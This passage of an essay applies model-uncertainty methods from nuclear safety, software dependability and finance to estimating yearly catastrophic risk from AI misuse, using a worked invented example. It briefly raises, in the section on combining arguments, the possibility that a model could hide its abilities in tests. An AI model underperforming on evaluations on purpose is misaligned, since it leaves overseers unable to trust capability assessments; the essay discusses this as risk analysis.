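Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. The loss would be at least 6.5 billion lives, the world's population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the product $P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$ has to be below about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, which they considered very optimistic, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume this without further argument. They concluded that the safety study should not settle the question and called for more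 work on both probabilities.

They were right that an argument that looks sound can't justify a probability of $10^{-40}$. Their case against relying on the study is weaker, because they had no evidence either that the chance of disaster was close to 0.15% if the argument was flawed.

### Assuming the worst about a flaw

Software engineers have dealt with the missing number by setting it to its highest possible value. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers a protection system that handles 4,603 test demands without failing. If the tests are realistic, this gives 99% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. If there is also a 1% chance that the tests are unrealistic, and the claim is counted as false whenever they are, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of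 the same kind can remove the original 1%, but not the 1% added because the tests may be unrealistic.

A similar problem came up in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. Its protection software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. Some of them seemed to reason that, because they were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat a weaker claim of 1 in 1,000 as certain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines when this reasoning is valid.

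Suppose an expert has confidence $1-x$ that the true failure probability is at most $y$, and will say nothing more. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is the average of the expert's beliefs about the failure probability. To find the largest average that fits the expert's statement, push every belief as far upward as it will go. The $1-x$ of belief at or below $y$ moves to $y$ itself, and the remaining $x$ moves to 1, meaning certain failure. The average is then

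$$(1-x)\,y + x \cdot 1 = x + y - xy.$$

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with $P(X \mid \neg A)$ set to 1. If an analyst is 95% confident that the yearly risk in the AI example is no more than 0.001, then $x = 0.05$, $y = 0.001$ and the bound is 0.05095, or about 5% a year. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt, so cutting $y$ to one in a million would still leave the bound at about 5%. The analyst would need to be about 99.9% confident that the risk is no more than 0.001 to support a bound of even 0.002 a year.

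Bishop and colleagues call the bound too conservative to be useful when it uses prior beliefs alone. It becomes much tighter once the system has operated without failure, because a system that was certain to fail would have failed on the first demand. They calculated the worst case that remains after different numbers of failure-free demands, for an expert who starts with 95% or 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 0.0005:

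| Failure-free demands | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

If each year without a catastrophe counts as one failure-free demand, the bound for the AI example drops from 0.051 to about 0.014 after one year and 0.0028 after ten. Much of the original 5% therefore comes from a possibility that a few years without a catastrophe would nearly rule out.

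But the method requires past operation to be representative of future operation, and it requires someone to notice every failure. Developers replace their models every few months with ones that can do new things. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of the method for self-driving cars. One applies evidence from an old version to a new one by assuming that the change was an improvement. This assumption is hard to defend for catastrophic risk, because a more capable AI may be better at its job and also more dangerous. Another extension, staged deployment, looks more promising because the operator limits exposure at first and expands it as safe operation accumulates.

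The bound in the table also never falls below $y$, however long the system runs. Bishop and colleagues show that the bound can fall below $y$ if the expert gives some prior probability to the system having no faults. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a system with no faults is a model that lacks the ability to cause the catastrophe.

### Adding a second argument

A second argument for the same conclusion can also reduce the doubt. If two arguments for the 0.001 estimate each have a 5% chance of a flaw, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. The total risk in the example then falls from 0.00195 to about 0.00105.

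If both arguments share a premise that has a 3% chance of being false, and each also has a 2% chance of a separate flaw, each argument still has about a 5% chance of failing. But the chance that both fail is about 3%, so the total falls only to about 0.0016. Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities is such a shared premise. METR supported the low rating with a partly different argument, based on the models' limited capabilities, but that argument would also be weaker if a model could hide its abilities in tests.

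Independence is rare even among more conventional safety arguments. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, modelled a case in which one argument used test results and the other a mathematical proof that the software met its specification. An error in the specification could undermine the proof and also mislead whoever judged the tests. In one fairly plausible version, the second argument cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, an entirely favourable second argument lowered overall confidence, though Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts. Using separate groups of people doesn't guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research finding that physicists around the world were overconfident for more than a century in their measurements of physical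 constants, such as the speed of light.

### The number nobody knows

The formula requires a value for $P(X \mid \neg A)$, and for AI there is no good way to get one. With a 5% chance of a flaw, a value of 0.1% leaves the total in the example at 0.001, a value of 2% gives 0.00195, and a value of 20% gives 0.011. An analyst's choice of this value can therefore raise the estimate elevenfold without any new evidence about AI.

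The 2% is high compared with the rates that correlated safeguard failures (0.005) and the missing power grid pathway (0.003) produced in the same example. If every flaw produced a rate of about that size, the total would be only 0.0011 or 0.0012. Replacing "flawed" with a weighted set of specific rival threat models would make the number easier to defend, but only for flaws that somebody has thought of.

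Using the formula in reverse is safer, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. If a regulator's limit were 0.0015 a year, the AI example would meet that limit only if the risk given a flaw were below 1.1%. The developer would then have to explain why it believes the risk is that low.

Ord and colleagues considered whether their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, an estimate of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million, a hundredfold increase. This defence is weaker for larger estimates. In the AI example, a 90% chance of error lowers the total from 0.00195 to about 0.0011, which removes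 most of the correction.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects more generally to assigning a non-trivial probability to a claim without offering new evidence for it. He raises this objection in the context of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major moral priority. Among the work he criticizes is Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), which builds on the reasoning of Ord and colleagues. Chappell argues that 99% confidence in a low-stakes model doesn't make the expected stakes low, because a credible rival model with the remaining 1% may imply vastly higher stakes.

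Thorstad answers that anyone can invent high-stakes claims. For example, he would give a probability below $10^{-100}$ to a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever. Mutually exclusive claims about the far future can't all have a 1% chance, so most must have tiny probabilities. Assigning a larger probability to a claim requires evidence. Small probabilities also compound, so an argument that needs three independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true, has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

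Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works and that his 1% was only an illustration. He accepts that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they think it deserves one. But he denies that sceptics can treat their own starting point as the default, because reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) further replies that, for AI in particular, the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny" and decision-makers who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgements.

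That last reply doesn't settle much, because the size of those probabilities is part of what the two sides dispute. Chappell is right on the logic, and a developer can't dismiss a catastrophe by showing that its safety argument is *probably* sound. But Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies to both numbers in the formula. The broad claim that the argument has a flaw somewhere has a good deal of evidence behind it, unlike a forecast of endless carols, but the 2% risk given a flaw has no such support. An analyst who adds this type of allowance to every premise also risks counting the same doubt several times, which matters when a safety case combines several bounds.

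The flaws that Anthropic found in its own arrangements provide a little of the missing evidence. Neither the gap in its filters nor the tests that were not offline led to anything close to a catastrophe. Two cases can't rule out a 2% risk, but a developer that records what happens each time one of its safety assumptions proves false will gradually gather evidence for a better estimate than a guess.

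## Measuring the spread across several threat models

An analyst who can't say how high the risk would be if the argument were flawed may still be able to write down a few rival threat models and calculate the risk in each. For the same situation in finance, Cont (2006), in *Model Uncertainty and Its Impact on the Pricing of Derivative Instruments*, proposed measuring the difference between the highest and lowest values that a set of credible models gives to one contract. Deciding which models belong in the set is the hard part, especially for AI.

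### The highest price minus the lowest

A derivative is a contract whose payoff depends on the price of something else, such as a share. A call option, for example, gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. Traders buy and sell common options all day, so their prices are public. A bank that sells a rarer contract has no price to copy and must calculate one from a model of how the share price moves. In March 1997 Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced a loss of $83 million because its model had overvalued a portfolio of interest-rate derivatives, and NatWest lost £50 million on mispriced options a few weeks later.

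Cont starts from the public prices. The analyst keeps only those models that reproduce the prices of commonly traded options (the benchmarks), at least to within the gap between what buyers bid and sellers ask. Adjusting a model until it does so is known as *calibration*. The analyst then values the rare contract $X$ with every model $Q$ that remains and calculates

$$\mu(X) = \max_Q E_Q[X] - \min_Q E_Q[X],$$

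where $E_Q[X]$ is the contract's value under model $Q$.

One of Cont's examples has a set of two models. In one, the share price moves continuously, and in the other it can also jump. Both value an ordinary call at 3.54, and their values match for all ordinary calls over a wide range of dates and strike prices. But a "knock-out" call, which becomes worthless if the share price ever reaches 110, is worth 2.73 under the continuous model and 1.63 under the jump model. The difference of 1.10 is 40% of the higher price, and more data on the ordinary options could not show which model is right.

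Cont lists several requirements for a measure of this kind:

- For an option that people trade freely, the measure should be no larger than the bid-ask gap. The market sets that price, so nobody needs a model to find it.
- If a trader can reproduce a contract's payoff without relying on a model, by holding shares or traded options, the only uncertainty left should be about the cost of those holdings. Reproducing part of the payoff should reduce the measure too.
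- The measure should be in money, on the same scale as the contract's market value. A bank can then compare it with other risks and set funds aside for it.
- It should fall as more options become freely traded, because each one gives traders another way to offset the contract's risk.
- Spreading money over two contracts should not increase it, since diversification normally reduces risk.

These requirements separate model uncertainty from ordinary market risk. A trader can lose a lot of money on a position built entirely from traded options, but the position's current value hardly depends on a model.

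Cont's set can also include models that disagree about which events are possible. This matters for AI because one threat model may contain a pathway that another leaves out. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) instead takes the worst case over all distributions within a certain distance of a reference distribution. The paper's usual distance measure excludes any event that the reference rules out.

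### Three threat models for one system

Suppose two more analysts study the AI system in the invented example. One expects AI to attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so that there are 20 serious attempts a year instead of 2. The yearly risk is then 0.01. The other expects AI to help defenders too, so that only 2% of the attempts that get past the safeguards with decisive help become catastrophes, instead of 10%. The yearly risk is then 0.0002.

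The reference model gives 0.001, so the spread is

$$0.01 - 0.0002 = 0.0098 \text{ a year.}$$

The spread is the same whether 20 attempts a year is a new number in the same model or a new account of who attacks. Cont considers the distinction between parameter and model uncertainty irrelevant for this purpose, because two settings of one model are two members of the set. The spread is also almost the same as the highest estimate, because the lowest estimate is close to zero.

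Cont's measure doesn't depend on which model the analyst chose as the reference. Barrieu and Scandolo (2013), in *Assessing Financial Model Risk*, wanted to know how risky that choice is, and defined three measures for it. Let $\rho_0$ be the risk under the reference model, and $\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ the highest and lowest risks in the set. The *absolute measure* is

$$AM = \frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho_0} - 1 = \frac{0.01}{0.001} - 1 = 9.$$

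Adding one gives the ratio of the worst case to the headline estimate, which is ten here. Barrieu and Scandolo say it generalises the multiplier that bank regulators apply to banks' own risk figures.

The *relative measure* locates the reference within the range:

$$RM = \frac{\rho_{\max} - \rho_0}{\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min}} = \frac{0.009}{0.0098} \approx 0.92.$$

The measure is 0 if the reference is the worst model in the set and 1 if the reference is the most optimistic. A value of 0.92 makes the reference look very optimistic, partly because the scale is linear. The worst estimate is ten times the reference and the lowest is a fifth of it, so on a logarithmic scale the reference would be at about 0.59, not far from the middle.

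The *local measure* is the value that the relative measure approaches as the set shrinks around the reference:

$$LM = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\rho_{\max}(\varepsilon) - \rho_0}{\rho_{\max}(\varepsilon) - \rho_{\min}(\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the set. Barrieu and Scandolo recommend it when the reference model is almost certain. They calculate it for value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small probability. If the set contains every distribution within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference, the answer is always one half, because a small enough set is practically symmetrical. If the set instead mixes a small share of other distributions into the reference, all with the same mean and variance, the answer depends on the reference. For a normal distribution and a 1% probability, their formula gives about 0.94.

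The local measure adds little for AI, where no threat model is close to certain. Mixing a share $\varepsilon$ of the two rival threat models into the reference raises the highest risk by $0.009\varepsilon$ and lowers the lowest by $0.0008\varepsilon$. The ratio is again 0.92 for any $\varepsilon$.

Countermeasures affect these measures differently. If a safeguard halves the risk in all three models, the spread halves to 0.0049, but the absolute and relative measures don't change. If identity checks on users instead cut the attempts in the many-attackers model from 20 to 5 and change nothing else, the worst case falls to 0.0025 and the absolute measure falls from 9 to 1.5. The headline estimate stays at 0.001, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of the checks.

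### Averaging instead of taking the range

The usual alternative is to average the models. If the analyst gives the reference model a weight of 0.7, the many-attackers model 0.2 and the defenders model 0.1, the average risk is

$$0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0027 \text{ a year.}$$

Nearly three quarters of this comes from the many-attackers model, which the analyst thinks is probably wrong. The calculation uses Ord and colleagues' formula, but replaces the unspecified possibility of a flaw with two specific rival models. The chance of a flaw is 0.3, and the risk given a flaw, previously unknown, is now the average of the two rivals' estimates, about 0.0067.

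*Bayesian model averaging* also updates the weights. The analyst multiplies each model's starting weight by the probability of the evidence under that model, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. This shifts weight towards the models that predicted the evidence better.

Cont has three objections to using model averaging for derivatives. People have little experience in assigning starting weights to whole models, the method requires a lot of computation, and it is designed to improve predictions, whereas a risk manager wants to know how wrong a prediction could be.

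Computation is not an obstacle in a model with four factors. The objection about weights is serious, since changing the weights to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 raises the average to 0.0045 with no new evidence. The objection about purpose is weaker for AI than for derivatives, because a regulator with a limit on expected catastrophes per year needs an expected value, and an average provides one. The range is more useful when deciding how much to distrust that value, or when the experts can't agree on any weights.

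### What could take the place of prices

Cont calls the benchmark prices essential. Without them, he writes, measures of model risk "may range between zero and infinity". Earlier methods that admitted nearly every model consistent with the basic rules of pricing often produced ranges too wide to use. Even many prices do not determine a single model. Cont shows several visibly different models that all fit the prices of the about 150 options quoted on the DAX, the German share index, on 13 June 2001.

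There are no such prices for AI risk. An analyst can still require each threat model to be consistent with whatever evidence exists, but this would not rule out any of the three in the invented example. They all assume a 5% chance of decisive help and a 10% chance that the safeguards fail. Even if evaluators measured both probabilities perfectly, the estimates would still differ by a factor of 50. Similarly, Cont's two models of the share price gave the same price for every ordinary option but different prices for the contract of interest.

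Uplift studies come closest to testing the chance of decisive help. They compare people who use an AI system with people who have only other sources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a 2024 study by RAND, a research organisation, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study tested only planning, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

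A null result also rules out less than it may seem to. Suppose 15 teams try a task with an AI system's help and none gets decisive help. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of decisive help could still be as high as 18%. With that 18% figure, the reference model would give 0.0036 a year instead of 0.001, and the many-attackers model would give 0.036.

Incident rates are better evidence of the number of attackers, at least in some fields. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that in cybersecurity, analysts can use recorded frequencies to check and correct their estimates of the number of attacks, their chance of success and the harm they do. Deliberate biological attacks are too rare and too varied for this, so analysts have to ask how a hypothetical attacker would fare.

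Even an accurate count of detected incidents can mislead if nobody knows how many went undetected. Suppose the developer in the example detects four serious attempts in a year, and that attempts occur independently. If it detects every attempt, the count fits the two models that predict two attempts far better than the one that predicts 20. The weight on the many-attackers model drops from 0.2 to almost nothing, and the average risk drops to 0.0009. But if the developer detects only one attempt in five, the many-attackers model predicts four detections, which matches the count. Its weight rises to about 0.99, and the average risk rises to 0.0099. The two estimates differ by a factor of eleven because they assume different detection rates, and the developer can't observe the true rate directly.

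The absence of catastrophes is even less informative. Ten years without one would lower the weight on the many-attackers model only from 0.2 to about 0.19.

Evaluation results are plentiful, but they measure what a system can do, not how often people will misuse it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues tied their nine cyber models to benchmark scores and found that the distribution of estimated risk almost always widened as the AI became more capable. They also found that the four factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing any one of them exactly would leave most of the uncertainty. These results describe uncertainty within each model and don't account for the chance that the model's structure is wrong.

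Cont has a second version of the measure for models that fit the benchmarks imperfectly. It keeps them in the set but subtracts their pricing error when looking for the highest value:

$$\max_Q \big\{ E_Q[X] - \text{error}(Q) \big\}.$$

The method subtracts each model's pricing error from its value when searching for the highest value, and adds the error when searching for the lowest. If a model values a contract at 3.00 and misprices the benchmark instruments by 0.50, it counts as 2.50 in the search for the highest value. This is attractive for AI, where every threat model fits some of the evidence badly. But the subtraction makes sense in finance because the value and the error are both in money. A threat model might be wrong by three attempts a year or by ten points on an AI benchmark, and neither converts naturally into catastrophes per year. The analyst would have to invent a conversion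 rate, which would act much like the weights that the method was supposed to avoid.

Evidence about AI can rule out some threat models, but it rarely tests a whole pathway to catastrophe at once. The remaining range of risk estimates depends heavily on which models the analyst was willing to consider.

### One model more or less

The table shows the example recalculated for different sets of models. When the analyst removes a model, they rescale the remaining weights. A new model gets a weight of 5%, taken proportionally from the others.

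| Set of threat models | Spread | Absolute measure | Relative measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0098 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.0027 |
| Without many attackers | 0.0008 | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Without defenders' gains | 0.0090 | 9 | 1 | 0.0030 |
| All three, plus correlated safeguard failures (0.005) | 0.0098 | 9 | 0.92 | 0.0028 |
| All three, plus many attackers with correlated safeguard failures (0.05) | 0.0498 | 49 | 0.98 | 0.0051 |

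Dropping the many-attackers model cuts the absolute measure from 9 to 0, which in Barrieu and Scandolo's terms means no model risk. A developer that chooses its own set of models could get this result by leaving out the most alarming one. It could get the same result honestly by using the many-attackers model as its reference, because the headline estimate would then be the worst case.

Removing the defenders model shrinks the set but raises the relative measure to its maximum of 1, because the reference is now the most optimistic model left. Barrieu and Scandolo note that this measure need not increase as the set grows, and they offer it for ranking possible reference models. It is a poor measure of whether uncertainty about a system has fallen.

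If safeguard failures are correlated, the true risk is 0.005 a year, five times the headline estimate. Adding this case to the set changes neither the spread nor the other two measures, because 0.005 lies inside the existing range. Combining correlated failures with many attackers gives $20 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ a year and multiplies the spread by five. An analyst who tests each doubt separately would miss this combination, and the evidence described above does not rule it out.

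The average is steadier, but it still almost doubles when the analyst gives the combined model a 5% weight. In finance, Cont can rely on a rough consensus about which pricing models are standard for each type of asset. AI has no such consensus, but an outside body could at least choose the set of threat models before anyone calculates the results, because otherwise a low spread may mean only that the analysts thought alike.

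### Parameters against structure

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued both sides of an earlier dispute in AI forecasting about whether to work on the numbers or the structure. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* won a third prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

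Bates took a model by Carlsmith (2021), in which six steps must all occur for AI to cause a catastrophe, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each time drawing one person's answer at random for every step. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

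The estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% because a different type of average is used. The simulation draws the steps independently, so the ordinary mean doesn't change, as Bates more or less acknowledges. Suppose that half of all possible worlds have a risk of 0.1% and half a risk of 30%. The geometric mean is 1.7%, but someone who doesn't know which world they are in faces a 15% chance of catastrophe. The 1.6% figure is therefore the wrong summary for decisions about expected harm. The simulation still shows that a middling average may come from many fairly safe worlds and a few very dangerous ones, which makes it valuable to find out which kind we live in.

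Bates also warned that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated, and that the literature search had found only one structural model to use. In a companion essay from 2023, Bates tested the effect of changing the structure while holding every step's probability at its average. The essay turned the six steps into a race, in which an out-of-control AI catastrophe had to happen before some other disaster and before researchers learned to make AI reliably safe. The estimated risk fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of that drop came from cases where another disaster happened first, so the world in the model did not become safer by the same amount. Bates concluded that AI forecasters had put too much effort into refining parameters and too little into questioning structure.

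The case for varying a model's structure is stronger than the case for varying its parameters, because the new structure changed the expected risk and the spread of answers about parameters did not. Much larger changes are possible. If six things each have an independent 75% chance of happening, and all six must happen for a catastrophe to occur, the risk is 18%. If all six must happen for a catastrophe *not* to occur, the risk is 82%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) considers a related model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster. Grossi argues that the way the layers depend on one another makes the total risk higher than someone with no idea how likely each layer is to hold might first guess.

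More recent work uses several models, but not always as alternatives to one another. SaferAI's nine cyber models describe nine different kinds of attack, all of which can happen in the same year, so analysts should add their risks together. Subtracting the lowest from the highest would only show that some attacks do more damage than others. To apply Cont's measure, analysts would need several competing models of the *same* attack, each consistent with the same benchmark scores and incident records. Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of building AI risk models, one based on scenarios and one on networks of conditional probabilities, and still list the use of multiple models among the field's open questions.

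## Finding the worst case near a reference model

The spread in risk estimates across a few threat models depends on which models the analyst thinks to include. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, instead start from a reference model and search every probability distribution within a certain distance of it for the one with the highest expected loss. These distributions form the *ambiguity set*. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had earlier used such sets to describe decision-makers who distrust their own models.

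The usual measure of distance is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the reference model gives outcome $x$ a probability of $P(x)$ and an alternative gives it $Q(x)$, the relative entropy is

$$D(Q\|P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

with natural logarithms. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $Q$ puts more weight on outcomes that $P$ treats as unlikely. It isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because $D(Q\|P)$ and $D(P\|Q)$ usually differ. Xu (2013), in *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, a thesis that sets out the same method in more detail, interprets it as the extra information someone would need before preferring $Q$ to $P$.

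### Deriving the worst case

Let $V(x)$ be the loss in outcome $x$, and let $\eta$ be the largest relative entropy the analyst allows. The problem is to find

$$\max_{Q:\, D(Q\|P) \le \eta} E_Q[V].$$

Xu suggests imagining a malicious adversary who alters the model to do as much damage as possible on a limited budget, $\eta$.

Searching through every distribution sounds hopeless, but the problem reduces to one variable. Take any positive number $\theta$. For every $Q$ in the set, $\eta - D(Q\|P)$ is at least zero, so

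$$E_Q[V] \le E_Q[V] + \frac{1}{\theta}\big(\eta - D(Q\|P)\big).$$

Now let the adversary maximise the right-hand side with no limit on $Q$. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't help, which means that $V(x) - \frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$ must be the same for every outcome. Rearranging gives

$$Q_\theta(x) = P(x)\,\frac{e^{\theta V(x)}}{E_P[e^{\theta V}]}.$$

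The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by an exponential function of its loss, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $Q_\theta$ into the right-hand side leaves an upper bound that depends only on $\theta$. The lowest such bound is equal to the worst case:

$$\max_{Q:\, D(Q\|P) \le \eta} E_Q[V] = \inf_{\theta > 0} \left\{ \frac{1}{\theta} \log E_P[e^{\theta V}] + \frac{\eta}{\theta} \right\}.$$

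*Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (Feng, 2019) proves the corresponding equality for a family of distance measures and for losses that depend on a portfolio's full history.

The calculation also takes little extra computation, because an analyst who has already simulated the reference model can reuse the same runs, giving each a weight proportional to $e^{\theta V}$. But reweighting can only change the probabilities of outcomes the simulation already contains. Reweighting the runs of SaferAI's cyber simulation, for example, would give more weight to the experts' most pessimistic values but leave the chain of steps unchanged.

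### A portfolio of loans

One of Xu's examples is a portfolio of 100 loans, each with a 1% chance of default. In the standard model, the Gaussian copula, each default depends partly on a factor all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the borrower's own luck. Under the reference model, the chance of more than five defaults is 3.7%. With $\theta = 2$, which corresponds to a relative entropy of about 0.23, the worst-case chance is 22.1%.

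Xu then examined what had changed in the worst case. The borrower-specific terms had barely moved, but the distribution of the shared factor had gained a second peak in the region where many borrowers default together. When Xu estimated ordinary parameters from the worst case and put them back into the standard model, the risk was lower than in the worst case at the same relative entropy. The portfolio was therefore most vulnerable to an error in modeling how defaults depend on one another, which no adjustment of the parameters would have fully exposed.

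An analyst can stop the adversary from contradicting known facts. At roughly the same relative entropy, fixing the average of the shared factor lowers the worst case from 22.1% to 18.6%. Fixing its variance as well gives 15.3%, and fixing its whole distribution gives 15.2%. With the whole distribution fixed, the adversary can change only the borrower-specific terms.

Such constraints could be more valuable for AI than the choice of $\eta$. Suppose testers have established that the AI system in the invented example gives decisive help in 5% of attempts and that the safeguards fail in 10%. Every alternative must keep both figures. Decisive help and safeguard failure can then coincide in at most 5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% if they are independent. With 2 attempts a year and a 10% chance that such an attempt becomes a catastrophe, the risk can't exceed

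$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.01 \text{ a year,}$$

however large $\eta$ is. This is ten times the headline estimate, but it is a firm limit on the damage from one false independence assumption. It still takes the number of attempts and the chance of the last step as known.

### The AI example as a yes-or-no event

To apply the formula to the whole example, let $V$ be 1 if a catastrophe happens in a given year and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss is then the probability of catastrophe, which is 0.001 under the reference model. With $\eta = 0.01$, the upper bound for each $\theta$ is

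$$\frac{\log(0.999 + 0.001\,e^{\theta}) + 0.01}{\theta}.$$

This is 0.0117 at $\theta = 1$, 0.0082 at $\theta = 2$ and 0.0096 at $\theta = 3$. Its minimum, at $\theta \approx 2.1$, is also about 0.0082, so the worst case is about 0.008 a year, eight times the headline estimate. With $\eta = 0.1$, the worst case is about 0.037. Breuer and Csiszár show that beyond a critical radius the adversary can make the worst outcome certain. In this example the radius is $-\log 0.001$, or about 6.9.

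We can also start from a level of risk and solve for the smallest $\eta$ at which the worst case reaches it. The table gives this $\eta$ for the risk in each of the rival models from earlier in the example.

| Rival model | Yearly risk | Smallest $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing power grid pathway | 0.003 | 0.0013 |
| Correlated safeguard failures | 0.005 | 0.0041 |
| Many attackers | 0.01 | 0.014 |
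| Many attackers with correlated safeguard failures | 0.05 | 0.15 |

An $\eta$ of 0.01 therefore allows for the first two errors but not for the many attackers.

These distances apply only when the analyst records just whether a catastrophe happened each year. If the analyst also records the number of attempts, the many-attackers model is much further from the reference model. For attempts that occur independently, the relative entropy between an average of 20 a year and an average of 2 is $20 \log 10 - 18$, or about 28, instead of 0.014. The worst case at $\eta = 0.014$ is still 0.01, because the adversary can raise the chance of catastrophe directly without changing the usual number of attempts. So an ambiguity set can cover the risk in a rival model without containing that model, and a value of $\eta$ means little unless the analyst also states what counts as an outcome.

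Reducing the example to a yes-or-no event also removes the advantage that Xu found in the loan portfolio, because the adversary can change only one probability and the worst case is therefore a different parameter value. The same can happen in richer models. *Model risk in mean-variance portfolio selection* (Baviera and Bianchi, 2019) proves that the worst case changes only the parameters in two portfolio problems with normally distributed returns, contrary to Glasserman and Xu's numerical results. To learn which structural assumption matters most, an AI risk analyst would have to apply the method to a model that still contains the separate steps.

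### Choosing how far to look

Breuer and Csiszár write that the radius "has to be chosen by hand". Finance has two main ways to guide the choice.

One way to choose $\eta$ is to include every model that the available data could not yet distinguish from the reference model $P$. If $n$ independent observations come from another model $Q$, the natural logarithm of the evidence for $Q$ over $P$ averages $n\,D(Q\|P)$. Evidence of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3, so detecting a divergence of $\eta$ takes roughly $3/\eta$ observations. A trading desk that records its profit or loss every day would need about 300 days to detect a divergence of 0.01. With a year of data, about 250 trading days, it might reasonably set $\eta$ at 0.012.

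In the AI example, each year provides one observation. Detecting an error of 0.01 would take about 300 years, during which developers would have replaced the system many times. With ten years of data, $\eta$ would have to be 0.3, which gives a worst case of 8.6% a year. That figure reflects the shortage of data more than anything known about the AI system.

The method works better for steps that testers can rehearse. In the invented example, the relative entropy between correlated and independent safeguard failures is about 0.028 per attempt, so a little over 100 recorded attempts, which testers can stage in weeks, should usually be enough to tell the two apart. But staged attempts can't show how many real groups will try, or what happens once an attack moves from the computer into the physical world.

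The other approach is to choose $\theta$ using past forecast errors. Xu used 12 years of returns from 126 large American companies to forecast the variance of daily returns on a portfolio of their shares in 2002. The forecast was 0.00021 and the actual variance was 0.00035. Xu chose a $\theta$ of 900, which raised the upper limit of the forecast to 0.00047, enough to cover 2002 with room for sampling error. Xu then applied the same $\theta$ to a forecast for 2008, the year of the financial crisis. The upper limit was 0.00058 and the actual variance was 0.00065. The margin covered most of the increase, but it was based on a single bad year and was too small when a worse year came.

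AI developers have no failed catastrophe forecasts to learn from. They have discovered that some of their assumptions were false, such as Anthropic's belief that its filters covered all its traffic, but Anthropic rated the risk in words rather than numbers both before and after the discovery. Even if it had used numbers, the size of the error would be debatable. In the invented example, a channel without safeguards raised the yearly risk to 0.00145 if few attackers used it and to 0.0055 if half of them did. The corresponding values of $\eta$ are about 0.00009 and 0.005, which differ by a factor of more than 50.

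Both approaches also assume that future errors will resemble those in the data. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the data may contain none of the relevant errors.

### Outcomes that the reference model rules out

The adversary can only multiply the probabilities in the reference model, so an outcome with zero probability stays at zero. If $Q$ assigns positive probability to an outcome with $P(x) = 0$, the relative entropy is infinite, so no finite $\eta$ is large enough to include $Q$.

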